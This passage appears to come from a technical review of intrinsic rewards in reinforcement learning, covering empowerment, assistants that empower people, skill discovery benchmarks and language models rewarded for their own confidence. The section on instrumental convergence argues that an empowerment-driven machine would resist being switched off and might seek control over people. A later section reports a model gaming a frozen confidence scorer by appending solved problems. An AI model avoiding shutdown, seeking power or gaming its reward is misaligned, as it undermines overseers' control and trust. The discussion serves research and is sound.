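An agent with 12 actions has about 15 million billion sequences of 15 steps, so the program's 1,000 samples cover almost none of them and can miss positions that few sequences reach. If one random sequence in a thousand reaches a position, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of finding it. If one in ten thousand does, the chance is under 10%. The estimate is therefore too low, and it favours places the agent can reach by several routes. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent is less likely to lose access to such places.

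Counting doesn't work if the results are partly random. The standard method in that case, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, repeatedly adjusts the probability of each action until the mutual information stops rising. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judges it too slow for a robot to use while it operates. Counting also fails for a robot arm or a vehicle, because its position can vary continuously and nearly every sequence ends somewhere slightly different. Researchers have tried several approximations:

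- *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats the effect of the actions as proportional to their size and adds bell-curve noise to the sensors. The capacity of such a channel has a known solution, which divides a fixed budget of effort among the directions in which the agent can push.
- A neural network can try to guess from the final observation which actions the agent took. The better it guesses, the more information the observation must contain, which gives a lower limit on empowerment. Methods for learning skills use the same idea.
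- The crudest substitute is to simulate a few random sequences and measure how widely the final positions spread. This is fast, but it mistakes random scatter for control if some places are noisier than others.

### A reward that outlasts learning

On the dry grid, an open cell gives an empowerment reward of 2.32 bits on the first visit and on the thousandth. Rewards for prediction error or learning progress would have vanished long before then. According to Salge and colleagues, the main difference from curiosity is that empowerment gives an agent something to do when it has nothing new to learn.

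But the agent needs a world model to calculate its empowerment, and the reward gives it little reason to improve a bad one. If the model predicts poorly in a room the agent has hardly explored, the effects of its actions there look random. Its estimated empowerment is therefore low and it stays away, even though exploring might reveal that it has plenty of control there. A curiosity reward could complement empowerment by encouraging the agent to explore the room and improve the model it uses to calculate empowerment.

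### A subgoal that becomes the goal

Safety researchers also had reasons to study agents that keep their options open. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping options open, because these help with almost any goal.

Suppose a road forks. The left branch ends in one town, and the right branch leads to a junction with roads to three others. A traveller equally likely to be heading for any of the four towns should turn right with probability ¾. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite work by Alexander Turner and others for the general claim that optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives.

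The traveller eventually drives to a town and gives up the other options, but an agent rewarded for empowerment has no destination. Suppose the roads are one-way and all four towns are dead ends. At the junction, the agent can drive to any of three towns or stay where it is, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In every town its empowerment would be zero, so it stays at the junction. The block-world agent that couldn't climb behaved similarly. Its program counted the positions it could reach by digging, and the agent kept those positions reachable by not digging.

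Most agents thus keep their options open as a means to other goals, but an empowerment-driven agent has this as its goal. Salge and colleagues say empowerment was originally meant to unify drives such as staying healthy, accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang. A machine that is switched off can bring about only one outcome, just like an agent killed by lava. If its model included the off switch, an empowerment-driven machine would have the same reason to avoid both. Other people could also be a problem, because their unpredictable behaviour acts as noise and lowers the agent's empowerment. The agent could keep its distance from them or try to control them. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent".

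How far this applies depends on what the agent observes and how far ahead it looks. The block-world agents looked about 15 steps ahead, considered only their own position, and lived in worlds of at most 168 blocks. An arm rewarded for control over its own joints for the next second would gain little from money. The argument becomes serious for a system that plans over months and observes a large part of the world. Nobody has built an empowerment-driven agent on that scale, but a designer who wanted a more capable agent would extend both how much it observes and how far ahead it looks.

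### Empowering a person instead

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed rewarding an assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps. Assistants usually try to infer what the person wants and then help with that, which can go badly if they guess wrong. An assistant that gives the person more control doesn't have to guess. Its reward is

r = r_general + c · (empowerment of the person)

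where r_general covers matters such as avoiding collisions.

They first tested this with a simulated person trapped on a grid by blocks that only the assistant could move. The person headed for a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The table shows how often the person reached the goal in 100 trials, and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
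|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue. The empowerment assistant always cleared a way out, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Goal inference works better than empowerment if the assistant can list the likely goals correctly.

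Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site, with a copilot that could override their controls. Both versions of the copilot learned from successful landings, but one also received a small bonus for how widely the lander's possible final positions spread. Players landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. They also rated the task as easier with the bonus, but they did not report significantly more control once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The weight c had to be small because a copilot with too large a bonus hovered and prevented landing, since a lander on the ground has few options left.

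Language models raise a further difficulty because nobody can list every text a person might write. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a more practical measure, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actual actions and later states. Unlike standard empowerment, it is not maximized over all possible ways of acting. Ellis and colleagues adapted it to a coding assistant. They reasoned that the assistant should write the predictable code, because predictable actions carry little information, and leave the decisions to the programmer.

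To train the assistant, the researchers took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to calculate the probability of each piece of text that followed. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. Their running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.37. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop before the fourth, where the programmer has a real choice.

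In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.08% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other model's, and it made fewer of them, about 208 per person instead of 333. In tests where a language model took the programmer's role, the assistant raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a model trained on ordinary continuations. These results are better evidence that the assistant is a good coding tool than that empowerment explains its success. The method uses the predictability of text as a rough upper limit on the programmer's influence, and people may simply like an assistant that ends its suggestions at a sensible point.

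### Options that serve no goal

Even an exact measure of a person's empowerment can reward the wrong kind of help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can do one of two things:

- It can let the person reach the goals. The person can reach any of the four at the first, second or third step, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits.
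- It can block all four goals and give the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step, the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone. That makes eight options per step, and 3 · log₂ 8 = 9 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment gives the person the board. Adding switches widens the gap without limit. The researchers compare empowerment with a measure of how likely the person would be to achieve each of a set of possible goals. The board scores zero on that measure, but someone has to choose the goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid. The researchers do not claim that either measure would be a safe objective by itself.

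A related risk, according to Myers and colleagues, is that empowerment may conflict with a goal whose pursuit limits a person's other options. For example, someone who spends their savings on a house has fewer choices afterwards but may still be glad they bought it. Myers and colleagues also note that changing one sign in the method would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment.

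### Effects on other people

An assistant that empowers one person may take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using random 5 × 5 grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moved boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence over the next three steps than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. Each percentage in the table comes from 100 grids.

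| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's reward did not depend on the bystander. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would not have helped the user.

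The objection also applies to goal inference, and more strongly when the assistant has more power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant using it gained less from freezing the bystander. The comparison counts any loss of influence, however small, so it is better evidence of how common the problem is than of how serious it is.

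One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Someone also has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count, and with more bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

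## Learning skills before a task is given

An agent with high empowerment could bring about many outcomes, but it may not have learned a policy for reaching each one. Skill discovery aims to teach an agent such policies before it is given a task. The agent first learns only from intrinsic reward, in what is called the reward-free phase. Researchers then give it a task with an extrinsic reward and measure how quickly it learns. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues rewarded simulated robots for recognisable behaviour in the first phase, and the robots learned to run, hop and do flips. Researchers who later tested other robots found that a longer reward-free phase often doesn't help, and that it can leave an agent worse off than no practice at all.

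### A guessing game with fifty codes

The method, known as DIAYN, trains one policy that takes a code as an extra input. A skill is what the policy does when it receives a particular code. With 50 codes, training works like this:

1. The program draws a code z, with the same probability p(z) = 1/50 for each. The agent keeps this code for a whole episode, an attempt of up to 1,000 steps.
2. The policy chooses each action from the current state and the code.
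3. A second neural network, the discriminator, sees only the state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is following code z.
4. The agent receives a reward that depends on this estimate.
5. The discriminator learns from the true code to guess better, and the policy learns to earn more reward.

The reward is

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

If the discriminator does no better than chance, it gives the true code a probability of 1/50 and the reward is zero. At a probability of ½ the reward is log 25, or about 3.2 nats, and at certainty it is log 50, or about 3.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

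This reward doesn't fade with practice as a reward for prediction error does, because the policy and the discriminator are both trained to make the discriminator's guess correct. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the state. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the method as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are whole skills.

Two design choices help keep the skills varied. First, the policy gets a small bonus for acting randomly. A skill that moves erratically stays recognisable only if it keeps away from the states that other skills visit, so the bonus pushes skills apart. Second, the codes stay equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned how often to use each code. It increasingly selected skills that were already distinctive, so the others got no practice, and in the researchers'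 comparison the effective number of skills dropped by a factor of ten.

### What the robots learned

The researchers trained three simulated robots without any extrinsic reward:

- The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over.
- The hopper, which has one leg, learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive.
- The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, but none of its skills walked in a straight line.

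Each skill was then scored with the standard reward for its robot, which mainly favours moving forward. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while ordinary learning algorithms that train on this reward reach 1,000 to 3,000. No ant skill scored more than 1,000, and an ant that does nothing gets nearly that much because the reward includes a bonus for survival.

The hopper had some help from its environment, which ends the episode when the robot falls. The reward is positive whenever the discriminator beats chance, so a skill that stays up for 1,000 steps can earn about 3,900 in total, while one that falls after 50 steps can earn at most about 200. This created an incentive to stay upright that was unrelated to diversity. Burda and colleagues hid the end of the game from their curious agents to avoid this kind of incentive. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the term −log p(z) partly because,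 without it, every reward would be zero or negative and the best strategy would be to end the episode as soon as possible.

### Three uses for the skills

An agent can use the repertoire by trying every skill on a new task, picking the best and continuing to train it with the extrinsic reward. All three robots learned their standard task faster this way than from random parameters. The comparison does not count the steps of the reward-free phase. That is reasonable if practice takes almost no effort and only scoring takes a lot, for example because a person has to judge each attempt, or if many tasks share the same practice.

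Another way to use the skills is to train a second policy that chooses between them. In one task, the ant had to visit five points in a fixed order and received a reward of 1 at each. The second policy chose a skill every 100 steps, or ten times in a 1,000-step episode. The ant did better with the skills than with two standard learning algorithms or an exploration bonus. In another task, a half-cheetah used its skills to learn to jump over hurdles. The ant improved further when the discriminator received only the position of its centre of mass, because the skills then had to differ in where they took the ant. This restriction works well if the designer already knows that the later task will require moving to particular places.

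The discriminator can also help a robot imitate a demonstration by identifying the skill most likely to have produced the demonstrated states. The half-cheetah copied an expert standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to copy a handstand.

### A benchmark with two phases

To compare the methods fairly, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, tested eight intrinsic rewards with the same learning algorithms. Each agent practised for up to two million steps without extrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. There were twelve tasks:

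- A two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run or flip.
- A four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run or jump.
- A robot arm had to reach one of four targets.

Three of the rewards, curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, random network distillation, and disagreement, depend on prediction. Disagreement trains five world models and rewards the agent where their forecasts differ. It largely avoids the noisy TV problem, because with enough training all five models learn to make the same forecast for a random screen. Two others, APT and ProtoRL, reward the agent for reaching states unlike those it has visited before. The remaining three, DIAYN, SMM, and APS, learn skills. DIAYN uses 16 codes here, while SMM and APS add a reward for spreading out over many states.

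Laskin and colleagues would have considered the benchmark solved if an agent had done as well after its 100,000 steps as the same learning algorithm does after two million steps on the task. The best methods reached 40 to 70% of that level. When agents observed exact coordinates, starting from random parameters worked about as well as most pretraining methods. Some tasks left little to gain. In the standing task, for example, the walker scored 899 when it learned from scratch and 947 with the best method after 100,000 steps of practice. Pretraining helped more when agents saw only images, probably because they also had to learn which features of an image matter.

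The table shows selected results for agents that observed coordinates. Each number is the average score over ten runs, after 100,000 steps on the task.

| Task and intrinsic reward | No practice | 100,000 steps of practice | 2 million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot walks, random network distillation | 229 | 229 | 826 |
| Four-legged robot walks, disagreement | 229 | 265 | 721 |
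| Four-legged robot walks, curiosity | 229 | 185 | 143 |
| Arm reaches top right, random network distillation | 94 | 168 | 140 |
| Arm reaches top right, APS | 94 | 186 | 81 |
| Arm reaches top right, DIAYN | 94 | 59 | 19 |

Random network distillation more than tripled the walking score, but only after long practice. For the arm, the two skill-based methods in the table did worse with more practice, and DIAYN did worse than no practice even after the shortest practice. When Laskin and colleagues averaged the results by type of method and robot, scores stayed flat or fell with longer practice in 9 of 18 cases. They consider this potentially the biggest drawback of the approach.

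Skill-based methods did worst on average, although APS had the highest scores on all four tasks of the four-legged robot after 100,000 steps of practice. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the methods have too few codes. Episodes in this benchmark don't end when a robot falls, so it has little reason to stay upright. If the discriminator has to recognise only 16 skills, a robot can earn the maximum reward of log 16, about 2.8 nats per step, by finding 16 distinguishable ways of lying on the ground.

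*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal scores for a later method on the version with images, but acknowledges that the environment is almost identical in both phases. This favours methods with a world model, since what the model learns during practice remains true during the task.

### Habits that carry over

In the benchmark, an agent keeps its neural networks for the second phase but loses its stored experience. After long practice with DIAYN, the arm therefore starts its task with a policy for reaching 16 recognisable positions and a value function that predicts reward for being in them. It has 100,000 steps to replace both. If none of the positions is near the target, replacing them could easily take longer than learning from random parameters. This explanation fits the fall from 59 to 19, but the experiment didn't test it.

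DIAYN's reward contains no information about later tasks, unlike the reward of the foragers that practised opening boxes before any food appeared. Suppose an arm can hold 50 positions that differ by one degree at a single joint. A discriminator that reads the joint angle precisely can tell them all apart, so they earn the same 3.9 nats as 50 useful movements. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference between states is enough to distinguish two skills. The bonus for random actions discourages such skills, because erratic movement would make positions this close together hard to distinguish, but the results for the benchmark's arm suggest that the bonus isn't always enough.

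The early reward also determines which skills the agent lacks. An agent that has practised walking only in curves can't walk straight by choosing a skill it already has, but it can still learn to with further training.

### Collecting data for every possible reward

An agent can avoid being stuck with the wrong habits if it keeps its data instead of a set of skills. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can collect enough data in a reward-free phase to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function that comes later. Their method applies to environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps:

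1. For each state and each time step, the agent pretends that being there at that time brings a reward of 1 and that everything else brings nothing. A standard algorithm learns policies that get there as often as possible.
2. The agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens.
3. From the records, it estimates how often each action leads from one state to another.
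4. When a reward function arrives, the agent computes the best policy for the estimated environment, without taking another step in the real one.

The designer chooses an error tolerance ε in advance. With high probability, the resulting policy's expected total reward is within a small multiple of ε of the best possible, and this holds for all reward functions at once.

The agent can safely ignore states that no policy is likely to reach. Take an environment with 100 states, episodes of ten steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, and let ε be 0.1. The proof excludes a state at a given step if even the best policy for reaching it succeeds less than five times in a million. There are 1,000 combinations of state and step, and missing one reduces the reward by at most 10, so ignoring all of them reduces the expected reward by at most 1,000 × 0.000005 × 10 = 0.05. The agent cannot ignore states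 that are easy to reach just because it has never tried them.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, learning a good policy for a single known reward takes about SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that an agent that has to be ready for every reward needs at least about S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. This is because it has to learn how likely each of the S next states is, whereas an agent that knows its reward needs to learn only how good each action's results are on average. With 100 states, the reward-free phase therefore begins to save episodes at around a hundred tasks.

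Jin and colleagues' method needs more episodes than this minimum, by a factor that depends on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a simpler algorithm that reduces the gap. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reduces it further with a counting bonus of 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so the bonus falls faster as the agent returns to a state.

Preparing for unknown rewards may not always take more data. Jin and colleagues leave open whether an agent would need less data if it had to prepare for only one unknown reward. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that no extra data is needed in linear environments, where what follows an action depends in a simple way on known features of the state and action. But the method of Jin and colleagues needs a list of all states, which does not exist for a robot whose joints move continuously.

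### Fewer skills than tasks

A skill-based agent keeps only a few policies, which cannot include the best one for every task. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out which policies such an agent would keep if it maximised mutual information perfectly. The paper describes each policy by the share of time the agent spends in each state when following it.

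For example, suppose a robot can follow any of four routines, or switch between them at random:

| Routine | Kitchen | Hall | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| D | 48% | 48% | 4% |

Mutual information is highest if the robot uses A, B and C equally often and never uses D. On average, it then spends a third of its time in each room. A, B and C each differ from this average by about 0.46 nats, measured in the same way as information gain, but D differs by only 0.27, so adding it would make the skills harder to tell apart. But if the later task is to stay out of the workshop, D is the best of the four, because the robot spends 4% of its time there with D and at least 10% with any other skill.

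The researchers prove that every skill found in this way is the best policy for some reward. Except in special cases, though, there are at most as many different skills as states, and any further codes duplicate those skills. The number of policies that are optimal for some reward can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the method finds at most ten different skills, while up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies could each be optimal for some reward. The calculation leaves out DIAYN's bonus for random actions and assumes a policy network that can represent any behaviour.

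The researchers also found an advantage to learning skills. If the agent begins a new task by choosing one of its skills at random, its average behaviour is the best possible starting point when someone picks the reward that is hardest for it. The best starting point minimises the sum of two quantities: the reward that the agent still misses after adapting, and how far it had to move from its original distribution over states. They compare this to placing a fire station so that the furthest house is as close as possible. The average of skills that are far apart lies between them.

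But the proof assumes that the agent can change directly from one distribution over states to another. A real agent changes the parameters of a network and has to learn by trial and error how those changes affect which states it visits. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the benchmark, where agents sometimes learned faster without any skills.

### Skills that have to lead somewhere

Since slight differences are enough for the discriminator, later methods also reward distance. METRA, from 2024, represents each state by a list of numbers φ(s), and each code z is a direction in the same space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

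r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Training adjusts φ to make this reward large, but the values of φ for states one step apart can be at most a distance of 1 from each other. The rewards in an episode add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z. An agent can therefore earn up to 100 if it ends 100 steps from its start, but at most 1 if it moves back and forth between neighbouring positions. Small changes of pose on the ground earn little for the same reason. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), METRA can learn to move simulated robots from images.

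*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) identifies two remaining problems. One arises because skill learners usually reuse old experience while φ changes during training. A path that pointed along code z when it was stored may later point in another direction, so the agent trains on outdated codes. The paper's method, GenDa, recalculates the code for each stored path from the current φ.

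The other problem is that a skill can depend on where the agent learned it. Park and colleagues trained a METRA agent that always started at position (0, 0). When they moved its starting point, the same skill code produced a different path. GenDa prevents this by hiding from the policy most of the information that φ already contains, such as the robot's position. The policy still receives information about the robot's body.

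Park and colleagues report that GenDa covered more states or tasks than METRA, DIAYN and two other methods in every environment they tested. It also found meaningful skills for a simulated dog and fish, where the other methods failed. They used four runs per method. These are among the strongest recent results, but coverage measures how varied the skills are rather than how much they help with a later task. Park and colleagues also argue that high coverage isn't sufficient.

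### From a list of skills to a policy for each reward

Recent work on reward-free pretraining often aims to skip learning in the second phase. Researchers call the resulting agents behavioural foundation models. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes how they work. In the reward-free phase, the agent learns features φ(s) of each state and, for every code z, a policy trained to maximise the reward φ(s) · z. When a task arrives, the agent uses a sample of states and their rewards to find the z for which φ(s) · z best fits those rewards, then runs the policy for that z.

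Suppose the features are a robot's forward speed and its height. A task that rewards twice the speed minus the height corresponds exactly to z = (2, −1). *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that when the features can express the reward exactly, the selected policy is optimal in theory. But no z can express the task of facing north if direction is unrelated to speed and height. This is true even if the agent faced north thousands of times during practice, because its features don't record direction.

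The tasks the agent can do immediately thus depend on the features it learned beforehand. A simple way to learn features is to train a network to predict those of the next state. The network can make prediction easy by giving nearly all states the same features, but *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* finds that this collapse leads to poor results on later tasks.

These models are also tied to the environment they learned in. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them for one fixed environment, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that they adapt to new rewards there but fail when the environment changes. Agents that use these models must still explore to find reward. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that in the usual tests, the agent is given a set of states with their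 rewards. If the reward is a user's reaction, the agent has to act before it can observe any reward. Bagot proposes using the model's own policies to search for the reward, which should help most if those policies already reach the states where it occurs.

Some researchers instead use information about the task in the first phase. *COLLIE* (2026) describes methods that use prior knowledge or people's choices between pairs of behaviours to steer an agent away from useless skills. This can also make practice safer. Laskin and colleagues warn that a robot without extrinsic reward might damage itself or its surroundings while it explores.

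Other methods look for skills in existing behaviour. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) divides recordings from games such as Minecraft into reusable skills and combines these into larger ones. In a first test, the hierarchy helped agents learn later tasks faster. Wayfarer, the method in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, learns skills while it works on the task instead of in a separate reward-free phase. The task therefore influences which experience it collects, and so which skills it can learn.

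## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

A language model may have thousands of mathematics problems to practise on but no solutions to learn from. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on such problems with the models' own confidence as the only reward. In mathematics, these models did almost as well as models trained with the correct answers. Later studies found that such gains usually fade with further training, and that a model's confidence can keep rising while its accuracy falls to zero.

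### Certainty and agreement

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy.

Developers usually train language models to reason by checking the models' work. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. People have to provide the answers or tests, which is expensive and may be impossible for problems they cannot solve themselves.

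Self-certainty is a reward that needs neither. It measures how far the model's predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely:

self-certainty = average over the tokens written of −(1/V) · [ ln(V · p₁) + … + ln(V · p_V) ]

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p₁ to p_V are the probabilities the model gives them at that step. The table shows the result for one step with a vocabulary of four tokens.

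| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Other researchers reward low entropy directly. Both measures favour text that the model predicts confidently, whereas a reward for prediction error would favour text it predicts badly. This is one reason to doubt that rewards for confidence count as curiosity.

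Majority voting rewards agreement instead. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. If eight attempts give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, the five attempts that reached 12 each earn 1.

Neither reward depends on the correct answer, so they can help only if a model tends to be more confident, or to give the same answer more often, when it is right.

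### Nearly as good as an answer key

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes seven solutions to each of 128 problems.
2. The program calculates the self-certainty of each solution.
3. It subtracts the average for that problem's seven solutions and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

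For example, if four solutions had self-certainties of 10, 12, 12 and 14, their scores would be −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The comparison was GRPO, a standard training method that uses the same procedure but rewards correct answers.

The researchers trained small Qwen models on 7,500 competition problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, which has about three billion parameters. MATH500 contains problems of the same kind as the training set, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems. In LiveCodeBench the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval it predicts what a program outputs.

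| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, models rewarded for self-certainty scored within four points of models rewarded for correct answers. They improved more at programming, although they had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because self-certainty rewards the whole line of reasoning rather than the final answer. The models wrote longer explanations and often reasoned in words before they wrote code.

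The programming result is less secure than the one in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B scored only 8.1% on LiveCodeBench when it was trained on self-certainty without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Self-certainty also had no advantage over rewards for correct answers on this benchmark in two other models. A model with seven billion parameters scored 19.0% when rewarded for self-certainty and 20.0% when rewarded for correct answers, while OLMo-2, which is from another family, scored 2.8% with either reward.

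The researchers initially had trouble training the larger models. The 7B model would solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training made this worse until they simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more solutions per problem.

They also tested using a frozen copy of the starting model to calculate self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to raise its score by adding an extra, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the current model calculated the scores, as its judgement changed along with its behaviour.

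### Losses after the twentieth update

A month later, in *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same 7,500 problems and tracked their accuracy over 80 updates. The table shows the results with self-certainty as the reward. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B had already been trained further to follow requests, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math had been trained on a large amount of mathematical text.

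| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Instruction-tuned 3B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 77.8% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 75.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 70.1% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 67.0% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The ordinary model's score on MATH500 rose for 20 updates, then fell below where it started. The instruction-tuned model mostly got worse from the start. Only the mathematics model kept improving.

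This conflicts with the results for Intuitor. Zhao and colleagues reported 61.2% on MATH500 after one pass through the problems (about 58 updates) and found no clear decline during a second pass. Both groups used the same model, problems, batch size and drift penalty, so the difference probably comes from other training settings.

The decline also varied with the reward. When Qwen3-4B, a newer model, was rewarded for low entropy, its MATH500 score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over 80 updates, but its score on the harder AIME competition problems fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

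Zhang and colleagues examined what had improved in the first 20 updates. They sorted the solutions of Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500 by whether the answer was right and whether the model had put it in the required box. The number of right answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, which accounts for the better score. But right answers in any format fell from 291 to 289, so the model had learned to present its answers properly rather than to solve more problems. After 40 updates, the number was down to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own counts add up to 261.)

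They use entropy to explain both the rise and the fall. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that self-certainty and two entropy rewards all make a model's predictions less varied. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" tend to appear where many continuations are possible, so training makes them rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates.

Rewarding a model for its own confidence can help at first. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder in a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept questioning the answer's format until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with low entropy as the reward, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added the terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

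An instruction-tuned model already has low entropy, so training can reduce its uncertainty only slightly. To test this explanation, the researchers blended the parameters of the ordinary and instruction-tuned versions in different proportions. Blends with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model improved with training, but a blend with 20% did not. The blends also differed in how well they followed instructions, so the experiment cannot show that entropy caused the different results.

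### The most common answer takes over

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation: these rewards make a model produce more of what it already tends to produce. For majority voting, one can calculate the increase.

Suppose training looks for the best balance between the reward r and a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, where β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy π then gives each solution y a probability of

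π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If a share p of the solutions reach the most common answer, those solutions have a reward of 1 and the others 0. The new share is

p′ = p · exp(1/β) / [ p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p ]

With p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is about 7.39, so

p′ = 0.6 · 7.39 / (0.6 · 7.39 + 0.4) ≈ 0.92

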